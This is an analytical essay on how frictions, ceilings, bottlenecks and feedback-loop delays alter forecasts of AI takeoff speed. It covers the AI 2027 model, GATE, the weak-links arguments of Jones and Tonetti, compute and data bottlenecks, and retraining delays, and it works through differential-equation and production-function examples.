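S is software efficiency, so S′/S is its growth rate. I stands for research inputs and θ (theta) for the productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra inputs help. If λ is 1, doubling the inputs doubles the growth rate, and if λ is smaller, some of the extra research is redundant. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, the same research inputs produce less growth as software improves.

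Suppose inputs grow on their own schedule at a constant rate n, so that I = I₀e^(nt). Multiplying both sides of the equation by S^β and integrating gives

S^β = S₀^β + (βθI₀^λ / λn)·(e^(λnt) − 1).

After enough time, the exponential term is so large that the starting level S₀ no longer matters:

S^β ≈ (βθI₀^λ / λn)·e^(λnt).

In the long run, software efficiency therefore grows at the rate λn/β, which does not contain θ. Research productivity affects the level of the path but not its eventual growth rate. If a friction multiplies θ by k, the right-hand side becomes k times as large. Because k·e^(λnt) = e^(λn(t − τ)), this is the same as moving the path later by

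τ = ln(1/k) / (λn).

If a friction halves the productivity of research, inputs double every year and λ is 1, then k = 1/2 and n = ln 2, so

τ = ln 2 / ln 2 = 1 year.

The friction halves what research achieves with its current inputs, but a year later there are twice as many inputs. From then on, research with the friction stays a year behind research without it. The lag is longer when inputs grow more slowly. If they double only every five years, the same friction causes a five-year lag. If they double yearly but λ is 0.5, the lag is two years. How fast ideas get harder to find doesn't change the length of the lag, but it does affect how much the lag reduces software efficiency.

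The lag builds up gradually. When the friction begins, software growth falls to half its baseline rate, as it does under rate scaling. Growth then recovers because software has improved less than in the baseline, so the remaining ideas are easier to find. It reaches 80% of the baseline rate after two years and 97% after five.

Unlike a fixed delay, a friction that slows the growth of inputs lowers the long-run growth rate, λn/β. If inputs double every two years instead of every year, n is halved, and so is the long-run growth rate. The table shows how many years each friction puts software behind a baseline in which inputs double every year, with λ equal to 1.

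| Years since the friction began | Research productivity halved | Growth of inputs halved | Rate scaling at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

For about three years, halving productivity causes a longer delay than halving the growth of inputs. After that, the delay from lower productivity hardly changes, while the delay from slower input growth approaches the pattern of rate scaling. The February adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff therefore affects the duration of takeoff as well as its date. A one-off loss of computing power would be more like the first column if companies kept expanding what remained at the same percentage rate.

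During a takeoff, AI supplies more and more of the research inputs itself. If they become proportional to software efficiency, so that I = cS for some constant c, the equation turns into

S′/S = θ·c^λ·S^(λ−β).

The rate of progress then depends only on the current level of progress, and a drag on θ again stretches the timeline. The same friction can both delay takeoff and slow progress during it.

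Suppose a friction halves research productivity from April 2025. Inputs double every year until coding automation, after which AI supplies all of them. If λ is 1 and software initially grows at its steady rate, the friction would delay coding automation in the *AI 2027* timeline by about nine months, to October 2027. Takeoff would then last 22 months, until August 2029. Rate scaling at 0.5 from April 2025 would also produce a 22-month takeoff, but a year later, from October 2028 to August 2030.

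### The missing diminishing returns in the *AI 2027* model

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake in the *Timelines Forecast* for its AI 2027 scenario, treating a temporary change in growth as permanent. The forecast estimated when the leading AI company would develop a superhuman coder, assuming no government slowdown or major supply disruption. In its model, improvements in AI sped up software research, which brought that date closer.

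In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that this model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of software research and the speedup then stayed constant, software efficiency in the model would grow twice as fast forever. The project had not noticed this assumption, which is easy to overlook because growing research inputs have kept past growth steady even as ideas got harder to find.

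With diminishing returns, a constant research speedup eventually puts software ahead of the baseline by a fixed amount of time. If inputs double yearly and λ is 1, doubling research productivity doubles software growth at first, but growth is a third above the baseline rate after one year and 7% above it after three. Software ends up one year ahead of the baseline and stays there. Without diminishing returns, its lead would grow by a year every year.

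The project's new model corrects the assumption about diminishing returns. With median parameters, it forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the most similar version of the old model. The project attributes about two years of this roughly five-year delay to a smaller effect from AI-assisted research before coding is fully automated. The effect is smaller partly because of the correction for diminishing returns. The new model also assumes less uplift from the AI systems that precede a superhuman coder, and about half of that change came from fixing a bug in how the old model estimated uplift between today's level and the superhuman coder's. The other three years come in roughly equal parts from new parameter estimates, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and an allowance for the computing power that experiments need.

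To keep software growing twice as fast as the baseline, AI's contribution would have to keep increasing. If research inputs double every year and λ is 1, the speedup from AI would also have to double every year. Similarly, to hold growth at half the baseline rate, a friction would have to keep getting worse, halving research productivity every two years.

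## Ceilings on deployment, output and speed

With a fixed lag or rate scaling, AI eventually reaches every milestone in the baseline. With a level ceiling it may not.

### Formulas for the three limits

The simplest correction is a hard level ceiling. The corrected trajectory follows the baseline x(t) up to a limit c and then stays there:

y(t) = min(x(t), c).

If the ceiling c is permanent, milestones below it keep their dates and those above it never arrive, so takeoff duration may be undefined, as in the earlier example. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to a permanent ceiling below full automation has a median arrival date of "never" for full automation, and even a 1% chance rules out a finite average date. A temporary ceiling delays the milestones above it by an amount that depends on how quickly AI catches up after the ceiling lifts.

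Many limits take effect gradually. On a logistic curve, growth slows as the remaining room shrinks:

y′ = g·y·(1 − y/c).

Here g is the growth rate far below the ceiling. By the time y reaches half the ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by half. If the baseline x grows exponentially at rate g, the logistic curve that starts out along it is y = x / (1 + x/c). It reaches a milestone m later than the baseline does, by

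log₂(1 / (1 − m/c)) doubling times.

A milestone at 10% of the ceiling comes 0.15 doubling times late, one at 50% comes 1 doubling time late, and one at 90% comes 3.3 late. This makes a distant ceiling hard to detect. In a review of *GATE* that Epoch AI published, the economist Benjamin Golub asks how the results would change if trends such as software efficiency, which doubles about every 16 months, were logistic curves that only look exponential so far. With that doubling time, a logistic curve would be less than 3 months behind the exponential trend at 10% of its ceiling and more than 4 years behind at 90%.

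A speed limit s restricts how fast the trajectory can rise:

y′ = min(f(y), s),

where f(y) is the baseline's speed at level y. Only the parts of the baseline that are faster than s take longer. If the share of tasks in the earlier example rises in a straight line from 20% in year 3 to 100% in year 6, it rises by about 27 percentage points a year. With a limit of 20 points a year, the remaining 80 points take 4 years, so full automation comes in year 7.

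The limit's effect depends on the shape of the baseline. Suppose AI goes from 20% to 40% in the first 2 of the 3 years and covers the remaining 60 points in the third. The limit does not affect the first 2 years, but it stretches the last year to 3, so full automation comes in year 8.

The next table applies all three limits to a version of the example in which the share grows exponentially, by 71% a year.

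| Limit | AI can do 20% of tasks | 50% of tasks | 100% of tasks | Takeoff duration (20% to 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | year 3 | year 4.7 | year 6 | 3 years |
| Hard ceiling at 60% | year 3 | year 4.7 | never | undefined |
| Logistic approach to 60% | year 3.8 | year 8.0 | never | undefined |
| Speed limit of 20 points a year | year 3 | year 4.8 | year 7.3 | 4.3 years |

A speed limit can also apply to a percentage growth rate, where it has a stronger effect than a constant drag. In the earlier example x′ = x²/10, a drag that halves the speed only delays the explosion from year 10 to year 20. If growth cannot exceed 20% a year, the limit takes effect in year 5, when x is 2. x then reaches 4 in year 8.5 and 8 in year 11.9, and it never becomes infinite.

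A limit can act on level or speed, depending on the milestone. If economic growth cannot exceed 15% a year, output can still rise without a ceiling, but an impact takeoff measured from 5% to 20% growth never finishes.

### How scarce inputs limit output

Ceilings often come from complementary inputs, where plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

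Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is output, K is physical capital, L is labour, including AI labour, and α sets the relative weight of the two inputs. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), expresses the same thing as σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and as labour grows without limit, output approaches

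Y = α^(1/ρ)·K.

Output cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the scarce input. If that input is capital and the amount of capital is fixed, this puts a fixed ceiling on the level of output. If capital grows by 5% a year, so does the ceiling. Output close to the ceiling can then grow little faster than 5% a year, so the bottleneck also limits the speed of growth.

The Full Takeoff Model contains a ceiling of this kind. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed. A house needs some materials that no amount of thinking can replace, so going from 100 billion to 1 trillion AGIs might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two. A fourfold rise equals nearly half a century of growth at 3% a year, and output can rise further once capital or technology improves. The ceiling applies only to AI's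 economic impact, so capabilities can keep rising while GDP is stuck.

Costs can limit deployment in a similar way. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, automation locks the economy into particular technologies, and the cost of this rises with the share of tasks automated, z. A planner maximises output minus that cost,

Y(z) − γ·z^(η+1)/(η + 1),

and so stops automating where the gain from one more task equals its cost:

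Y′(z) = γ·z^η.

The strength of the friction is γ (gamma), and η (eta) controls how quickly its cost rises. A higher γ lowers the automated share, z, provided that the gains from further automation fall quickly enough. For example, if the gain falls evenly from 1 for the first task to 0 for the last, and η is 1, then z = 1/(1 + γ). Automation then stops at 80% of tasks if γ is 0.25 and at 50% if γ is 1. If better AI doubled the gain from every task, these limits would rise to 89% and 67%. A ceiling measured today may therefore rise as AI improves.

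### The economists' case for a low ceiling

Some economists expect AI to add little to output for a decade or more. In May 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of capital and labour, by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite this figure alongside a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over a decade, these come to roughly 1% and 7%.

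According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), low estimates are based on the reasoning that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and that evidence of cost savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI. This gives a ceiling for a particular period and set of tasks. AI can now do many tasks that it could not do in May 2024, and the ceiling rises as AI becomes able to do more.

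Jones and Tonetti make a different argument, which would hold even if AI became infinitely good at a large part of the economy. They treat tasks as links in a chain, in which the weakest links hold back total output. If machines do a set of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for now. The formula gives these multiples of current output:

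| Elasticity σ | Software (2% of GDP) | One third of GDP | Half of GDP | 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.25 | 4 | 400 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Automating all of it would then raise GDP by about 19% (they report 18%). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a newer calculation by Charles Jones, in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and replacing it also raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2, and gives Davidson's fourfold ceiling if the elasticity is raised to two thirds and the share stays at half. Whether the gain is modest or very large can therefore depend entirely on how well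 abundant tasks make up for scarce ones.

History gives the weak-links view some support. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as much computing power as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. This suggests that improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon runs into a ceiling, and that automating more tasks raises it. The estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call "heroic measurement".

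In the model's projections, weak links usually act as a long delay. If automation continues at its historical pace across the business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raises this 2040 growth rate to 13%.

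Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few per cent of tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the business-sector version, the two paths look the same for 75 years, so growth data would be almost no help in telling which one the economy was on.

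Critics mostly dispute how long human labour will remain the weak link. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Energy and other inputs would still limit output, but the elasticity between human and automated tasks would no longer matter.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that innovation in Jones and Tonetti's model improves all tasks through a single stock of ideas. In practice, firms have strong incentives to direct research at whatever is holding them back. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, to the slowly growing supply of human labour.

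Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Automation* that, even in standard growth theory, growth can become infinite in finite time when tasks are strong complements. In their model, data makes machines better at automated tasks and lets them take over new ones, and unlike capital, it does not wear out. Complementary tasks create a ceiling only if some essential task also stays scarce.

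### Adding bottlenecks to *GATE*

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tested how much growth in *GATE* would slow with more bottlenecks. The model already treats tasks as complements, with a default ρ of −0.65, or an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. It still produces very fast growth, because investment can add AI workers far faster than the human workforce can grow. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

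They then switched on three optional additions. The first, an R&D wedge, represents developers investing too little because others capture much of the benefit from their research. The second is investor uncertainty: there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, so investors are not sure that full automation is possible. The third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks, which leaves the tasks that AI cannot do short of labour.

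| | Default run | With added bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in world output during partial automation | above 20% a year, with 30% of tasks automated | 12% a year, with 40% of tasks automated |
| Tasks automated when growth passes 30% a year | 50–70% | close to 100% |
| Initial AI investment, as a share of world output | 24% | about 15% (R&D wedge and uncertainty only) |

The bottlenecks roughly halve growth in the middle of the transition but do not prevent explosive growth at the end. Growth of 12% would still match the fastest growth of East Asian economies in the 20th century. The comparison does not show how many years the bottlenecks add, because it relates growth to the share of tasks automated rather than to dates.

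The investment figures are a reason for caution, because *GATE*'s default run puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, and even 15% of world output would be around $16 trillion. Actual investment is far lower, and Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason. If investors are holding back because they expect regulation or doubt that robots will soon be cheap, a friction missing from the model could delay automation considerably. The model also leaves out the time new technologies take to spread and the market power of AI companies. On the other hand, it may understate growth, because it leaves out productivity gains from sources other than AI and does not allow software to improve explosively on its own.

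Adding more bottlenecks until the forecast looks reasonable is not a good solution. Potlogea and Ho warn that this raises the question of "whether we're forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome", so they leave the additions off by default. A forecaster can reduce this risk by setting the strength of each bottleneck from separate evidence before running the model.

### Can compute stop a software intelligence explosion?

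A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. Sceptics argue that a shortage of computing power would end it early, because researchers must run experiments to find out which ideas work. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this argument using the production function above, with Y now standing for the pace of software progress, K for compute and L for cognitive labour. If compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weight, the pace cannot exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times its current value.

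The resulting speed limit depends heavily on ρ. Epoch AI cited an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which limits software progress to about six times today's pace. Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is most likely for AI research. The formula gives these speeds, as multiples of the current pace:

| Increase in cognitive labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
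|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

Forethought concludes that compute would matter little in the early stages and much more later. The table only partly supports this, because at a ρ of −0.2, a 1,000-fold increase in cognitive labour already makes progress only a third as fast as it would be with no hard limit.

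Much of the case for a weaker bottleneck is that the economic estimates come from conditions unlike an intelligence explosion. They typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Most also cover short periods, before firms have reorganised production around the newly abundant input. Estimates over longer periods are higher, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research within days or weeks.

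Forethought also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms do not make those more numerous. But if those experiments were the main constraint, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute and the world can now run fewer experiments of that size.

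None of this establishes the right value of ρ for AI research. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

### Would a shortage of data stop it or slow it?

Training data could also limit AI progress. AI companies improve their data partly by recording skilled people at work and by building exercises from software that people have written. Once AI is better than any human expert, it has to produce better examples itself. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects this to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, because the extra difficulty should be about the same at each later step.

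Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If scarce data multiplies each of these times by 1.5, they become 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each step still takes half as long as the one before, so the bottleneck works like rate scaling at 67% of the baseline speed. This depends on the multiplier staying constant. If it doubled at every step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each improvement would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear.

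A lack of training data could also slow AI research. Today's AI systems learn existing methods from millions of articles and code examples written by people, but no such material will exist for methods that AI invents. AI might therefore match human researchers on current techniques but fall behind them on its own discoveries. Companies could respond by generating many examples or by developing systems that learn from less data. Forethought expects any slowdown to be temporary and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

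Some sceptics think AI will be held back in the wider economy because it would need millions of examples of every job. Forethought replies that AI researchers could discover a method that learns as efficiently as people do. The learning method behind AlphaZero can master both chess and Go, even though a program trained on chess cannot play Go. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to share these records, which often contain what gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought thinks exclusive contracts and competition would overcome most of this resistance. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, but this assumes an efficient learning method that does not yet exist.

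Data shortages could also delay the start of the explosion, because companies may first have to collect examples of many kinds of research work.

Limited compute remains the more serious threat to acceleration. Some algorithmic improvements work better at larger training scales, so progress might be much slower if training runs stopped growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. Forethought accepts that this dependence on scale could plausibly block an explosion. In the software equation from *GATE*, with AI supplying all the research inputs, progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ/β is 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes 21% less time than the last. If dependence on scale halves that ratio to 0.75, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last, so software keeps improving but ever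 more slowly. A true ceiling on the level of software efficiency would come from the limits of how efficient software can be, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes the distance to those limits in its model.

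## Delays inside the feedback loop

A delay that recurs in every round of a feedback loop slows growth instead of just postponing it. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build, and its owner then spends the income from it on a second. The second opens four years later than it would if building took no time, and a third, funded the same way, opens six years later.

### How a delay slows exponential growth

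In the simplest feedback loop, x grows in proportion to its own level, so x′(t) = g·x(t) and the growth rate is g. If each addition takes τ years to start contributing, the increase today depends on the level τ years ago:

x′(t) = g·x(t − τ).

Suppose x settles into steady growth at a rate λ, so that x(t) = e^(λt). (Here λ is a growth rate, not the exponent in the earlier equation for software research.) Substituting this into the equation and dividing by e^(λt) gives

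λ = g·e^(−λτ).

The factor e^(−λτ) is x's level τ years ago as a fraction of its level today. If g is 30% and the delay is 2 years, λ is about 20%. At that rate, x was about 67% of its present level 2 years ago, and 67% of 30% is about 20%.

To find λ for other values, multiply both sides by τe^(λτ):

λτ·e^(λτ) = gτ.

The Lambert W function solves equations of this form. W(z) is the number w for which w·e^w = z. For example, W(0.6) is about 0.40, because 0.40·e^0.40 ≈ 0.6. In this case w is λτ and z is gτ, so

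λ = W(gτ) / τ.

A delay inside the loop has a much larger effect than the same delay outside it. At 30% growth, x takes 15.4 years to rise a hundredfold. A 2-year delay outside the loop extends this to 17.4 years, and one inside the loop extends it to 22.9 years. With the delay inside the loop, the shortfall also keeps growing after that, as it does under rate scaling with a k of 0.67.

Dividing the formula by g shows how much of the original growth rate survives:

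λ / g = W(gτ) / (gτ).

This fraction depends only on gτ. A 1-year delay at 30% growth and a 10-year delay at 3% growth both give gτ = 0.3, so both leave 79% of the growth rate. The same delay therefore removes a larger share of the growth rate when growth is faster. A 2-year delay reduces 3% growth to 2.8%, 30% growth to 20% and 300% growth to 72%. If growth speeds up during a takeoff while the delay stays the same, no single value of k describes the whole takeoff.

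*An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) describes how an industry grows when it expands as fast as it can by reinvesting in its own production capacity. Growth is limited by the time the industry needs to pay for more capacity if construction is quick by comparison, and by construction time if construction is much slower.

A forecaster also has to know whether the baseline growth rate already includes the delay. Measured growth does, because real economies have always had to wait for new buildings and machines. Rearranging the formula gives the rate without the delay, g = λe^(λτ). With a 2-year delay, measured growth of 3% corresponds to an underlying rate of about 3.2%. If AI made the underlying rate ten times as high, actual growth would rise to about 21%, whereas multiplying the measured rate by ten would give 30%.

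### When investment responds gradually

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked whether AI that can replace human workers could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. One argument for such growth is that investment can add AI workers much faster than the human workforce can grow. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu test whether this argument still holds if investment takes time to have an effect. Their model has three equations:

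dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η(sY − I)

Y = AK.

K is capital, which here includes AI workers, and Y is output per year. Each unit of capital produces A units of output per year, and people save a fraction s of output. I is realised investment, the investment now adding to capital. It moves towards current savings, sY, at a response rate η, closing half of any gap in ln 2/η years. The distributed lag described earlier has the same gradual response, with an average wait of 1/η, but here the response affects the capital that produces future savings.

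Without a delay, capital would grow at the rate As. To find the growth rate with a delay, suppose that everything grows at the same rate λ. Then I = λK, and the second equation becomes

λ² + ηλ − ηAs = 0.

The positive solution is

λ = η·(−1 + √(1 + 4As/η)) / 2.

If As is 30% and the average wait is 2 years, λ is about 21%, slightly more than with a fixed 2-year delay. Part of each investment takes effect almost immediately, and in a growing economy this more than makes up for the part that takes longer than average.

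Erdil and Besiroglu highlight the case in which η equals As. The formula then gives λ = 0.618·As, where 0.618 is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, so the economy grows at roughly 60% of its rate without the delay. If that rate is 30%, the average wait is 3.3 years and growth falls to 18.5%.

The table compares the two kinds of delay. For a gradual response, g is As and τ is the average wait.

| Product gτ | Delay that gives this product at 30% growth | Growth rate left with a fixed delay | Growth rate left with a gradual response |
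|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 months | 91% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 1 year | 79% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 2 years | 67% | 70% |
| 1 | 3.3 years | 57% | 62% |
| 2 | 6.7 years | 43% | 50% |
| 10 | 33 years | 17% | 27% |

A forecaster who knows only the average length of a delay can use either formula if the delay is short, because its shape then hardly matters. The choice of formula makes a noticeable difference when delays are long or growth is very fast.

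Erdil and Besiroglu think that investment delays are probably a few years long, so they expect the delay to reduce growth by a constant factor. They consider this uncertainty much smaller than the uncertainty about A and s. They conclude that a forecaster can safely ignore the delay and perhaps choose the other parameters a bit more conservatively.

This is reasonable for the question Erdil and Besiroglu were asking. Rearranging their formula shows that an economy with a 2-year average wait grows at 30% only if it would grow at 48% without the wait. In their main calculation, growth just reaches 30% if people save about 20% of output and an AI system that does the work of one person costs $15,000. With the 2-year wait, the system would have to cost about half that. They base the cost on a best guess of how much computation the human brain does, which could easily be wrong by more than a factor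 of two.

The delay is harder to ignore in a forecast of takeoff duration. If it slows growth to 70% of the baseline rate, every doubling takes 43% longer. Leaving out a delay always makes the forecast too fast, whereas uncertainty about A and s can make it too fast or too slow.

### What economists knew about time-to-build

Time-to-build is economists' term for the wait between investing in capital and being able to use it. According to the survey *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), William Stanley Jevons recognised its importance in 1871, and Michał Kalecki linked it to business cycles in 1935. In 1982, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that it can turn changes in technology into larger economic fluctuations. The survey also cites data on US firms from 2000, in which a new facility took about two years to install on average, whatever the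 state of the economy.

Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, added this delay to the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. Versions of this model lead to the same equation as the simple loop above. In the survey's notation, the fastest growth the economy can sustain is the solution of

z = Ãe^(−zd),

where z is the growth rate, Ã is the rate without a delay and d is the construction time.

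Bambi also proved that the economy oscillates as it approaches its steady growth path. A burst of investment produces a burst of new capital d years later, which funds another burst of investment, and the oscillations gradually fade. Growth in the first years after a delay appears can therefore be well above or below the long-run rate λ.

How much a delay slows growth also depends on when the money is spent. In *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth*, Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues (2016) allowed spending to follow any pattern over the life of a project. They proved that any time-to-build lowers the maximum growth rate, and that early spending lowers it more because the money is unproductive for longer. With 2-year projects, an economy that spends mostly near the end of each project grows about 0.3 percentage points faster per year than one that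 spends everything at the start, and is 37% richer after 100 years. With 5-year projects, it grows about 0.7 percentage points faster and is 110% richer after 100 years.

For AI, this suggests that a data centre slows the feedback loop less if its owner buys the chips just before opening than if the owner spends most of the money at the start, even when both take equally long to build.

Unlike Erdil and Besiroglu, Bambi and colleagues let people choose how much to save. In their model, the economy's growth rate is

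(ξ − ρ) / σ.

Here ξ (xi) is the maximum growth rate if people reinvest everything, ρ measures their impatience, and σ measures how much they dislike changes in consumption. A delay makes investment less rewarding, so people save less, and growth falls by a larger percentage than ξ does. For example, a fixed 2-year delay reduces ξ from 10% to about 8.4%, a fall of 16%, but if ρ is 4%, actual growth falls by 26%. A takeoff model that holds the savings rate fixed leaves out this extra slowdown.

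### Accelerating growth and finite-time explosions

A delay can also change whether accelerating growth reaches infinity. In an earlier example, x starts at 1 and follows x′ = x²/10. It reaches infinity after 10 years. With a fixed delay of 2 years inside the loop, the equation becomes

x′(t) = x(t − 2)²/10.

On this path, x is finite on every date. For the first two years, its speed depends only on values of x from before the start, which are finite, so x is still finite at year 2. The values from those two years determine the speed for the next two, so x is also finite at year 4, and the same argument applies to every later period. It works for any fixed delay, however short, as long as the accelerating term acts only after the delay.

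A gradual response does not rule out infinity. Suppose the speed v adjusts to x²/10 at the response rate η:

x′ = v

v′ = η(x²/10 − v).

When x is large, x² grows much faster than v, so the equations are approximately x″ = ηx²/10. One solution is

x = 60 / (η(T − t)²),

which becomes infinite at time T. Some of the response is always immediate, and that is enough to keep the explosion going.

The next table shows when x reaches various levels, assuming that it was constant at 1 before the start.

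| | x reaches 2 | x reaches 8 | x reaches 1,000 | x becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | year 5.0 | year 8.8 | year 10.0 | year 10 |
| Gradual response, 2 years on average | year 6.5 | year 12.9 | year 17.2 | year 17.6 |
| Fixed delay of 2 years | year 6.9 | year 14.2 | year 21.7 | never |

Real systems run into limits long before infinity, so the last column matters less than the others. If software could improve only eightfold, it would reach that limit little more than a year later with a fixed delay than with a gradual response. The path with a fixed delay stays finite but keeps accelerating, rising from about 150 in year 20 to around 90,000 in year 24.

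The delays stretch the end of the takeoff much more than the beginning. Going from 2 to 8 takes 3.8 years without a delay, 6.4 years with a gradual response and 7.3 years with a fixed delay, so the delays make it roughly 1.7 and 1.9 times as long. Going from 8 to 1,000 takes 1.2, 4.3 and 7.5 years in the same three cases. A forecaster who applied the slowdown from the first period to the second would expect the second to take less than two and a half years.

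### Retraining AI from scratch

A new AI algorithm often helps only after developers have used it to train a new model. Training a leading system took about three months in early 2025. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Davidson examined whether this wait could prevent a software intelligence explosion.

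Davidson first asked how many times software efficiency must double for the pace of software progress to double once AI has fully automated AI research. His median estimate is about five, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, developers must also halve the training time, or training will take up a growing share of each cycle. They can do this by using one more doubling of software efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation and in half the time, instead of training a more capable one. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five.

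With retraining, the pace of progress doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, rather than 13% less. Starting from the same initial doubling time, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 19% longer. In an aggressive scenario where a single doubling of software would double the pace, retraining raises the number to two, and the series takes 71% longer.

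This analysis assumes that developers can shorten training by running more of the computation in parallel. If they cannot, retraining could slow progress much more. On the other hand, the analysis treats research and training as separate steps, although developers can keep improving their algorithms while a model trains.

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models that start just after a developer has trained artificial general intelligence in 100 days. In one, better algorithms improve the AI immediately, and the developer uses all the computing power from the training run for research. In the other, the developer uses half for research and half for further training. The AI's productivity is proportional to its total training, and later training counts for more because the algorithms are better. Further training adds little to the total at first, because the AI has already had 100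 days of training. The total is 1.6 times its original size after 60 days and 13 times after 200 days.

Software reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. The table shows how the results depend on the speed of acceleration and the length of the initial training run.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, 30-day initial run | With retraining, 100-day initial run |
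|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Some of this slowdown probably comes from splitting computing power between training and research. If research speed is proportional to computing power, giving research only half of it would double the time even if training took effect immediately.

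Software can still reach infinity in this model because the developer trains the AI continuously, so each new algorithm starts to help at once. If every improvement had to wait for a separate 100-day training run, that fixed delay would keep the level of software finite.

A threefold slowdown is far more than the 20% from the first analysis, mainly because the spreadsheet assumes AI research becomes about ten times as fast while training still takes 100 days. In the first analysis, progress speeds up gradually and developers shorten their training runs along the way, so training is already much shorter by the time research is ten times as fast. Different parameters explain a small part of the difference. The spreadsheet result of 16 months uses three doublings instead of five, and with three doublings the first analysis would give a slowdown of about 30%.

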